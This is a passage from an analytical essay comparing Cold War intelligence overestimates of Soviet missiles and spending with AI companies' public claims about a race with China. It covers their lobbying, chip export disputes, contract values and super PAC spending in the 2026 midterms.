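The CIA also calculated what Soviet forces would cost at American prices. Its *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put the 1976 total at about $120 billion, one third more than the United States spent. This method makes a large conscript army look very expensive because it prices every soldier at American rates of pay.

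From 1976 the CIA also estimated that Soviet defence spending was rising by 4 to 5% a year, and spokesmen for Presidents Carter and Reagan warned of a "spending gap". In 1982 CIA analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2%, and that spending on new weapons had barely grown. The agency told Congress in 1983. Garthoff writes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his colleagues then stopped mentioning the matter. In 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency agreed that the slowdown had begun in 1974, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The correction had therefore reached Congress about nine years after the slowdown began.

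Military spending was still a heavy burden because the Soviet economy was growing even more slowly. The two agencies put the burden at 15 to 17% of GNP in the early 1980s, and Garthoff thinks that figure is too low. Soviet records cannot settle the question because the state set prices arbitrarily, and even its leaders did not know what their forces cost.

### The window of vulnerability

The most important dispute concerned the 1,000 silo-based Minuteman missiles. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. By the end of the decade many American analysts expected the Soviets to be able to destroy about 90% of the American ICBMs with some 210 of their own missiles. New American missiles would not arrive until the mid to late 1980s, and the years in between became known as the "window of vulnerability". In 1981 Henry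 Kissinger was predicting "five to seven perilous years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981).

The calculation was very sensitive to accuracy, which analysts express as the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. If that radius is *a*, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance *r* of its target is

1 − ½^(*r*²/*a*²).

Suppose a warhead has to land within 300 metres of a silo to destroy it, every missile works, and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo. If *a* is 250 metres, the attack destroys 86% of the silos, and about 140 of 1,000 American missiles survive. If *a* is 400 metres, it destroys 54%, and about 460 survive.

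Podvig checked the American figures against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party leadership. American intelligence had estimated the accuracy of the improved missiles that the Soviets began testing in 1977 at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, put it at 350 to 400 metres. Those tests covered a shorter distance than a real attack would, so the missiles may have been even less accurate over their full range.

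In 1974 the American agencies thought the earlier Soviet missiles were accurate to about 470 metres at best. Team B considered that too complacent, and later estimates assumed about 400 metres. The Soviet figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the 1974 estimate had already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision overstated it further.

Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union was barely as capable of destroying missile silos as American intelligence had believed it to be a decade earlier. Soviet silos were also much weaker than the Americans believed. In 1985 none could withstand more than about 1,500 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, whereas American estimates ranged from 5,000 to 25,000. Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads through the 1980s, but in 1981 and 1982 American intelligence forecast about 10,000 by 1988.

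The alarm had a second weakness, and finding it did not require Soviet records. Even if a Soviet attack destroyed every American silo, American submarines and bombers could still devastate the Soviet Union. The agencies had said so in 1973, and a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft said so again in 1983, although it was still using the old, alarming figures for missile accuracy. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, also concluded in a 1993 review of American nuclear forces that the Pentagon had overstated the threat to the silos.

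### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Missile records are better evidence of what the Soviets could do than of why they built so much. In the early 1990s John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull asked former Soviet generals, analysts and arms officials about the reasons for the buildup. They did the study for BDM, a Pentagon contractor, which completed it in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published it with a commentary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

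The study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred. A Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 had concluded that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. But the Americans also made an error that could have been more dangerous in a crisis. They came to discount the chance that the Soviets would strike first if they believed an American attack was imminent, although Soviet planners kept that option open.

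Several officials blamed the arms industry for the size of the build-up. They said it delivered more weapons than the armed services requested, kept obsolete models in production and built some systems the military did not want. Design bureaus competed to produce different missiles for the same task. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, the industry objected that workers would lose their jobs. Podvig's documents support part of this account, since the Soviet leadership had approved three new multiple-warhead missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and keep down the cost of converting silos.

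These officials describe state-owned weapons suppliers with more power over policy than Convair ever had. American analysts took the output of the Soviet factories as a sign of aggressive intent. An arms industry can therefore inflate a threat without making any claims about the rival country, because the rival counts the weapons and infers intent from them.

The testimony has weaknesses. The witnesses were recalling events up to 25 years old, and some of the generals had their own quarrel with the industrialists. One general, Makhmut Gareev, said that when the industry's leader became defence minister the armed forces had been "taken over by the enemy". Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not convinced that the industry had determined the size of Soviet forces.

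If the industry had that much power, American restraint might have changed little. Hines (1995) argues in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* that American misjudgments had little effect on the arms race because Soviet production responded only weakly to American actions. Yet the officials also said they wanted more ICBMs because they believed the United States was trying to stay ahead. Both could be true if fear of the United States justified a build-up and the industry determined its size.

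### Why some errors lasted longer

The missile gap lasted about four years and ended soon after satellites could photograph most of the likely sites. The estimate of missile accuracy took about six years to correct, from the tests of late 1977 to early 1984. Podvig's check against Soviet documents came 24 years later. A photograph shows how many silos a country has, but not how close a warhead will land or what it cost to make.

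Good evidence did not guarantee that forecasts would be corrected. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that the forecasts for individual Soviet weapons were each plausible but together required an enormous and very unlikely increase in spending. They could not tell which programmes the Soviets would cut. By 1986 they had a method that used thousands of simulations to adjust the total, and their director proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's estimate, but it was rejected. In December 1988 US intelligence agencies still forecast 80 to 120 new Blackjack bombers by the late 1990s, although the Soviets had already scaled the programme back. In 1991 the agencies lowered the figure to about 40.

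Officials could also protect themselves by discounting what they read. Hines, who had worked as an analyst in the US government, writes that defence secretaries such as Harold Brown and James Schlesinger typically used the basic data and ignored the interpretation that came with it. He thinks some of their successors in the 1980s were less sceptical. He also admits that he overstated Soviet readiness to attack with conventional forces, to counter colleagues who thought the Soviets would use nuclear weapons almost casually. Some decision makers took him to mean that the Soviets were planning to start a war, which he did not believe.

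American taxpayers paid much of the cost of these delays. The window of vulnerability had strengthened the case for the MX, a large new ICBM that was supposed to survive a Soviet attack. The Scowcroft Commission rejected the idea that the Soviets could disarm the United States, but it still recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, whose supposed weakness had been a reason to build the missile.

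## What AI suppliers have said about China

AI suppliers have made much of their case about China in public, through newspaper ads, hearings, earnings calls and submissions to the White House, so anyone can compare a firm's claims with its requests and its products. Lanphier, by contrast, took his claims about Soviet missile tests to the CIA in private.

The closest parallel to Lanphier's visit to the CIA dates from 2017. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so his lab could keep up. One official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The story is second-hand and gives only one official's opinion of Altman's motive. But intelligence officials, unlike readers of a newspaper ad, could check such a claim,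 and at least one of them discounted it, much as the buyer does in Crawford and Sobel's model.

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan gave Americans a real reason for concern, though a public target thirteen years away was hardly comparable to the Manhattan Project. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that put the AI contest on a par with the space race.

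*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, follows the AI race narrative from 2017 to 2025. Liu's companion article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, sets companies' statements beside the export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation they wanted. This method is good for establishing who said what, but it doesn't measure how often the same companies made other arguments.

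Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded the research organisations CSET and RAND, which Liu thinks helped to shape the Biden administration's chip controls. Liu discloses the funding and criticises both supporters and opponents of the controls, so the funding does not seem to have made Liu less critical of the supporters.

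### Break-ups, privacy and facial recognition

Technology companies first used the race to resist rules that had little to do with AI safety. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation of the largest technology companies, published a history of such arguments. It treats his remark as an objection to consent requirements, while Transformer treats it as an objection to restrictions in general. These readings differ because a company can accept a consent rule and still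 oppose further limits.

An Associated Press photographer photographed Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, which included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case he was asked about splitting up Facebook. He had prepared the argument in advance, but he may also have believed it. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an attempt to win favor with the Chinese government. Both his public attitude to China and his company's problems in Washington had changed since then.

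Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made the same case in 2019. She said Americans also worried about the power of Chinese companies, and that "these companies are not going to be broken up". China later fined Alibaba and Tencent in an antitrust campaign against its largest firms. The fines did not break the companies up, so her prediction held, but the campaign undercut the suggestion that China left such firms alone.

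In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper on the national security risks of four antitrust bills. One of its stronger points was that a bill restricting mergers would bind American firms but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior security officials then signed a similarly worded letter. According to AI Now, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to the big technology companies. A legislator who took the letter for independent advice would have had no reason to discount it, which is when theory predicts that a biased message will mislead.

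The US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race with China in opposing a federal privacy bill in 2022. Arguments of this kind often assumed that Chinese companies could do as they liked with personal data. AI Now cites a growing body of Chinese data-protection law that contradicts this assumption, though it does not assume that China enforces these laws well. On this point the claim about China went beyond the evidence, and anyone could have checked it without secret intelligence.

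Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave the race argument institutional backing. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created. In 2021 it recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial AI providers and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. When it closed that October, he and its director started a privately funded successor, which argued for "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI. Yet the commission had also called the concentration of the AI industry in a few large companies a threat to American competitiveness, which suggests that it was not simply serving Google.

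### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted passages from the 15 hours of testimony into themes. Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were promoting the nation's values and interests by building it. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

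The category is broad. It includes both a warning from William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, that rules had to be weighed against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area" and Altman's request that new laws not stop innovation at small companies, which did not mention other countries. Leach gives representative quotations but no frequencies, so the analysis cannot show whether China came up in most of the testimony or only occasionally.

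The quotations do not support Leach's further claim that senators adopted the nationalist theme after industry witnesses had laid it out. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Dally did not testify until the third, and Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, made the plainest industry statement about China at the fifth. Coons may have picked up the idea from industry elsewhere, but he could equally have come to it on his own.

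Gupta cautioned the senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" to regulation. Zuckerberg and the Chamber of Commerce had warned of Chinese rivals who faced fewer rules, whereas Gupta presented China as an example of excessive ones. Both accounts led to the conclusion that America should regulate lightly. No speaker contradicted himself, but since opposite descriptions of China led to the same conclusion, it probably does not depend much on what China does.

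Companies had ways of dealing with regulators besides the race argument. Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025), in *Strategising imaginaries* (*Big Data & Society*), studied documents from 2017 to 2023 by companies based in China, Germany and the United States. They identify slogans such as "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good" as a key corporate strategy for coping with regulatory pressure and political differences between countries. Anyone who searches company texts only for mentions of China will miss this strategy and tend to overrate the race argument.

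At the first hearing, in 2023, Altman said he feared that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world". By May 2025 his emphasis had changed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that he asked a Senate committee that month for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China at the same hearing, so Altman was addressing people who already accepted the premise of a race with China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is right, suppliers have reason to mention China whatever they believe.

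### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House 15 pages of proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. All five of its main requests involve China.

| Request | The part China plays | What OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption, with a voluntary federal partnership in place of state laws on the security of frontier models | State laws are easier to enforce against American firms than Chinese ones | Lower costs and less liability |
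| Export controls that shut out China but let more countries buy freely | American AI has to spread through the world before Chinese AI does | More customers and data centres abroad |
| Copyright law that allows training on protected works | Chinese developers will use such works regardless | Cheaper training data and a defence in court |
| Tax credits, loans, government guarantees and faster permits for infrastructure | Investors will otherwise fund projects that China backs | Cheaper compute and energy |
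| Faster government adoption, and money for custom national security models | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces | Direct sales |

OpenAI uses its strongest language about copyright. If Chinese developers have unrestricted data and American companies lose the right to train on protected works, it says, "the race for AI is effectively over. America loses". It does not estimate how much worse American models would be, or consider that companies could pay for the works, which would raise costs without ending the race. OpenAI may be right that China would not enforce foreign copyrights. The Chinese laws that AI Now cites do not refute this claim, because they concern personal data.

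The submission lists four Chinese "strategic advantages". The first two are an authoritarian state's ability to gather resources quickly and the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. The other two are regulation by American states and the copyright laws of democratic countries, both of which OpenAI wanted governments to change or override. The submission does not list any Chinese weaknesses, although OpenAI's support for chip controls implies that China has at least one.

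Of OpenAI's requests, preemption of state law bears most directly on safety. Its example is California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before releasing them. OpenAI proposed instead that companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". It also wanted the government to develop standards for evaluating frontier models and to share classified intelligence about threats. Good federal standards could in principle provide as much safety as a state law, but under this plan companies could decline to take part.

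OpenAI was more restrained about the size of the American lead. It called DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model whose release in January 2025 had alarmed Washington, "at best on par with several US models", and concluded that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". A firm intent on inflating the threat could have made much more of R1, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek for users, which gives it a reason not to praise the product. It resolved this conflict by presenting R1 as both a sign of China's progress and a danger to its users, citing privacy, possible manipulation by the Chinese state and the model's greater tendency to explain how to commit crimes. American missile manufacturers never faced the same conflict during the Cold War because they did not compete with Soviet missile makers for customers.

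A smaller request shows how a general argument about China can support a specific commercial rule. OpenAI asked for faster security approval for selling AI tools to federal agencies. Its suggested criteria included being incorporated in the United States and having a "first-party" model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI met both, but a small company that built its product on someone else's model would fail the second.

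OpenAI also asked the government to compare American AI with that of competitors and adversaries, and to test foreign models itself. This request weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to keep officials dependent on its word, because officials who could run these tests and comparisons could check what suppliers told them about China.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column on the submissions from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judged that technology platforms were using DeepSeek's success to push controversial policies. The columnist disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic and that he hosts a podcast for *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI sent a second letter to the White House science office (OpenAI, 2025). It begins by stating that the United States "currently leads the world in developing artificial intelligence", and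 it repeats that keeping the lead is a matter of national security.

### Chips for China

The dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic is the best test of how far a supplier's policy position depends on what it sells, because both companies accept that America is competing with China and must stay ahead. On 27 July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". On 1 December Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended such sales in prepared remarks for two House committees, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G" and letting China take the lead in AI infrastructure.

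Amodei bases his argument on what AI may soon be able to do. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of countries that would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. Under his plan, authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face an alliance whose AI-equipped forces were stronger than theirs.

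Huang argues that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. In his view, American controls shield Huawei from competition, so it can grow, improve its products and set its own technical standards, as he believes Chinese firms did in 5G mobile networks. He said in May 2025 that restrictions had already strengthened Chinese competitors and weakened American companies. He also argues that if developers around the world write software for American chips, the United States keeps its influence even over AI that China builds.

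Recent events give both Amodei and Huang some support. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, reported in November that new American rules would restrict Chinese access to advanced chips and overseas data centres, and would probably slow the development of Chinese models. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, as Amodei would hope, and China was pushing harder for self-reliance, as Huang would expect. The slowdown comes before the rival industry, so the two men's disagreement depends largely on when AI will become decisive. Someone who expects that within a few years will care about the delay, while someone who expects decades of ordinary competition will worry more about Huawei.

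Nvidia's own accounts weaken part of Huang's argument. The company said that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200 chips it had American licences to sell. If Beijing is already keeping out American chips, Washington cannot prevent a protected market for Huawei simply by permitting sales. Huang could reply that American controls provoked the Chinese restrictions, which would be an example of the security dilemma, but the market would still be closed.

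H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or less than $0.9 billion, but Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. Anthropic's gain from strict controls is harder to see. They weaken its Chinese competitors and also leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic.

Huang was also speaking under pressure. The committees were examining Nvidia's safeguards and whether anyone had diverted its chips to China, though they had not established this. The day before his interview, Nvidia announced it would expand its compliance programme to cover more than 100,000 data-centre chips in the field. By then, journalists were presenting the race as fact. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) introduced China as America's "rival in the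 race to dominate artificial intelligence".

### Six suppliers compared

Palantir makes the bluntest claims and has the simplest interest in making them. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either America will own AI or "our adversaries China and Russia" will. In February 2025 its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Palantir supplies the military, so its warnings about an arms race also imply more sales, and investors may well hear them as good news.

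Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, another military supplier, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In a letter to Trump, he wrote that China was spending ten times as much on putting AI to use. These are different measures, so both could be true, but a listener who remembers only the ratios will think the gap has tripled.

Meta now often leaves the argument to others. The American Edge Project, which it funds, ran advertisements in 2025 saying that America was in an AI race with China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, the group's head, Doug Kelly, said that American lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. A critic in Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours military restraint, accuses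 the industry, and Meta in particular, of using the race "as a shield against regulation". Microsoft, Meta and Amazon belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, which has opposed tighter export controls. Microsoft's interests are mixed, because it rents out computing power worldwide but has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

| Supplier and product | What it says about China | What it wants | Effect on its revenue |
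|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: chips | Controls give Huawei a protected market | Licensed sales to China | Higher, if China admits the chips |
| Anthropic: models | China could overtake America if it builds powerful AI first | No powerful chips or chipmaking tools for China | Probably higher, because Chinese competitors would be weaker |
| OpenAI: models | The American lead is narrow and shrinking | Preemption, free use of training data, state support for infrastructure | Higher, apart from sales lost in China |
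| Meta: advertising and models | State laws let China surge ahead (its lobby group) | No patchwork of state AI laws | Protected from new costs |
| Microsoft: cloud computing | Transformer cites only its trade group | No tighter chip controls | Probably higher, through data centres abroad |
| Palantir: military software | America is at war with China | More Pentagon spending on AI | Higher, through contracts |

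Every policy in the table would help the firm that wants it, but this is weak evidence of bad faith, because companies rarely lobby against themselves, whether they are sincere or cynical. The disagreement between Nvidia and Anthropic over chips is more informative. If the danger from China alone determined the policy, two well-informed American companies should reach similar views. Instead, each takes the position you would expect from what it sells. That suggests commercial interest shapes the policies they propose, though they may have better reasons for their shared fear of China.

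The dispute also departs from the simple version of Olson's theory, in which exporters play down a threat that would close their markets. Nvidia warns of a different threat, Huawei's growth, and argues that exports would counter it.

Investors also use the argument. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest risk AI poses. An investor with stakes in many AI companies can oppose regulation in general without taking a position on chips.

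### Suppliers in China and Europe

Companies outside the United States also link their products to the national interest, though less often to victory in a race. *Strategising Imaginaries of AI Governance* (2024), the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's announcement of a talk on the research by Mao and colleagues, lists "AI made in Europe" among the ideas that companies promoted. The phrase appeals to regional pride and independence, and a European supplier can use it to present its smaller size or Europe's stricter rules as a reason to buy.

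In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. That is an ambition for a company, and Transformer found little sign in Chinese debate of the American idea that one laboratory will win a race for the whole nation. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. He says the narrative of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". He also co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*, so his judgment and that history are not independent. His claim concerns only the race to superintelligence, so it does not rule out Chinese appeals to self-reliance.

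Some companies also benefit commercially from those appeals. If Huang is right about the protected market, Huawei gains from American controls and again when Chinese officials respond by demanding domestic chips. Tencent and Alibaba buy chips, so they have the opposite interest. Their warnings about delays may be accurate, but they also give both governments a reason to allow the sales.

### The suppliers' own case

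The suppliers can fairly argue that people who build a technology often see first where it leads. Wang had been warning about Chinese AI for years before DeepSeek released R1, and officials who had dismissed him as a salesman would have been less prepared for it. His commercial interest justified checking his claims but didn't justify ignoring them.

Some suppliers also held their views before they had a product. OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell when Altman reportedly warned about a Chinese Manhattan Project, although he was asking for billions of dollars and so still had something to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a clearer example. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a fund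 that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He might have started the fund because he believed his forecast, or written the forecast to attract investors, but in either case he now gains when others agree with him.

A supplier's request is better evidence of sincerity if granting it would cost the supplier money. OpenAI proposed barring China and its closest allies from American AI systems. This would close a large market to OpenAI, but China already blocks ChatGPT, so OpenAI would lose little. Amodei's call in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down developing new capabilities could cost Anthropic far more if its competitors did not slow down too. The call is also consistent with his position on chips. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead allows more safety, so someone who wants time for safety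 research has a reason to hold back the nearest foreign rival.

Outsiders can learn most about a company's motives by checking whether its claims change when its interests do. Zuckerberg's shift from courting China to warning about it allows such a check, but Washington's attitude to China was changing in the same years, and he may have changed his mind for the same reasons others did. Private documents would help more than speeches, though they too have limits, because executives write notes and emails for colleagues who share their interests.

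Huang and Amodei may both be sincere, as the missile makers seemed to be to Howard Stoertz, the CIA analyst who dealt with Lanphier's claims. A chief executive spends his days with colleagues and customers who share his point of view, and he can reach the conclusion that suits his company without lying.

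## What suppliers earn and spend

### Contract ceilings and actual income

Palantir addresses its warnings about a military race partly to its own customers. In the summer of 2025 the US Army reached an agreement that lets it and other defence agencies buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software over as long as ten years. The Army describes that sum as a cap and not a commitment. Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Army has to pay only a guaranteed minimum and doesn't necessarily plan to spend the rest.

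Not all of the business was new, because the agreement combined 75 existing contracts. Palantir held 15 of them and was a subcontractor on the other 60. The Army justified the change by citing bulk discounts and faster purchasing. Palantir's revenue from all customers nearly doubled to $2.31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*). Even if the Army spent the full $10 billion at a steady pace, Palantir would receive $250 million a quarter, or about 11% of its sales at the current rate.

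An earlier Palantir contract had a ceiling well above its expected value. In December 2024 the Army extended its use of Vantage, which helps it manage recruiting, logistics and finances, and which an army would want whether or not it was in a race. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024) gives the ceiling, but Palantir valued the contract at $400.7 million over up to four years.

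The $249 million figure for Scale AI's 2022 deal with the Defense Department is also the contract's value, not the amount paid. Meta later agreed to pay more than fifty times as much for just under half of the company, so that deal was not the main reason investors valued Scale.

| Supplier | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $10 billion | Maximum sales under the Army agreement, over up to ten years |
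| Palantir | $400.7 million | Stated value of the Vantage extension, over up to four years |
| Scale AI | $249 million | Value of a 2022 Defense Department deal |
| Palantir | $2.31 billion | Revenue from all customers, third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion | Revenue, first half of 2026 |
| Nvidia | $89.0 billion | Data-centre revenue, quarter to July 2026 |

Palantir depends on governments more than the other large suppliers do, yet in 2026 its commercial revenue in the United States overtook its government revenue for the first time. It still has a strong interest in Pentagon spending, but it is no longer in the position of Convair, which needed the government to order its missiles.

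Federal help for data centres and power is harder to add up, because much of what suppliers have asked for, such as tax credits, loan guarantees and faster permits, would lower their costs rather than appear in a list of contracts. Rouhandeh (2026) writes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the Trump administration has been "pouring billions into the sector". For a firm like OpenAI, which spends heavily on compute, this support may well be worth more than any military contract.

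However, Washington cannot give suppliers everything they need to build. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Suppliers therefore have a reason to persuade the public, not just generals and members of Congress, that the country is in a race.

### What the race costs them

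Governments that believe in the race also take business away from suppliers. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge over the H20 chip was more than Palantir could expect to receive in four years of its Army agreement if the spending were spread evenly.

Huang describes a $50 billion market in China. Winning all of it in a single year would raise Nvidia's revenue by about 13% from its current annual rate. Nvidia now makes almost none of those sales, but they are still large enough to justify a great deal of lobbying.

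A supplier can also lose control of its own product. When a company tells the US government that its models could decide the balance of power, it gives the government a reason to want a say in who uses them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had long supported this kind of law for others, arguing for strict controls on chips.

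These costs make it less likely that suppliers promote the race purely to increase sales, since a careful supplier with only that motive would have foreseen some of them. But they don't rule it out, because Nvidia bears most of the cost of the chip controls, while a company that sells only military software bears almost none and can talk about war with China at little risk to its sales.

### Two networks with opposite aims

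The AI industry's election money comes from two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Federal filings show that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

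Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Dario Amodei as a $1 million donor to Public First. His company, Anthropic, has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that the money does not go to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because once the nonprofit's policy work is paid for, it can raise other money for campaigns.

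Both networks have one arm for each party. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups (which do not disclose their donors), according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre wants tighter limits on such giving. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The two totals differ because donors also paid for advocacy outside elections and some of the money had not been spent.

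Both sides of the fight over preemption were well funded, one with money from Anthropic and the other with money from OpenAI's president, although Olson's theory predicts a lopsided contest. In the most expensive election race, the side that wanted more regulation spent almost twice as much as the other.

That race was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of it, or 42%, was spent supporting or opposing Bores. Sataua's post-election figures are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

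### The retreat in the autumn

After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million in hand. Sledge found that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A campaign finance researcher at Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and feared losing jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

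By the end, Leading the Future had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Money from the two networks and their allies went to these candidates in some of the closer races:

| Race | Source of the money | Candidate | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a data-centre super PAC | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
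| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future's Republican arm | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future's Democratic arm | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First's Republican arm | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First's Republican arm | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won |

The AI money gave Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, a slogan against her, "Data Center Darline", and Andrews won by more than four points. The money may not be why Graham lost, because Republicans did badly generally that year and lost control of Congress. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races.

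Super PACs can make such results look better by spreading small sums over races that their candidates are bound to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors took as their model, did this. Fairshake announced a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White thinks such networks get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, and that a record like this will weaken that fear.

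Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by the end of October. Rouhandeh describes a *Newsweek* scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. On data centres, Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. This pattern doesn't show that the money bought politicians' views on AI, because donors who helped people who already agreed with them would have produced the same one.

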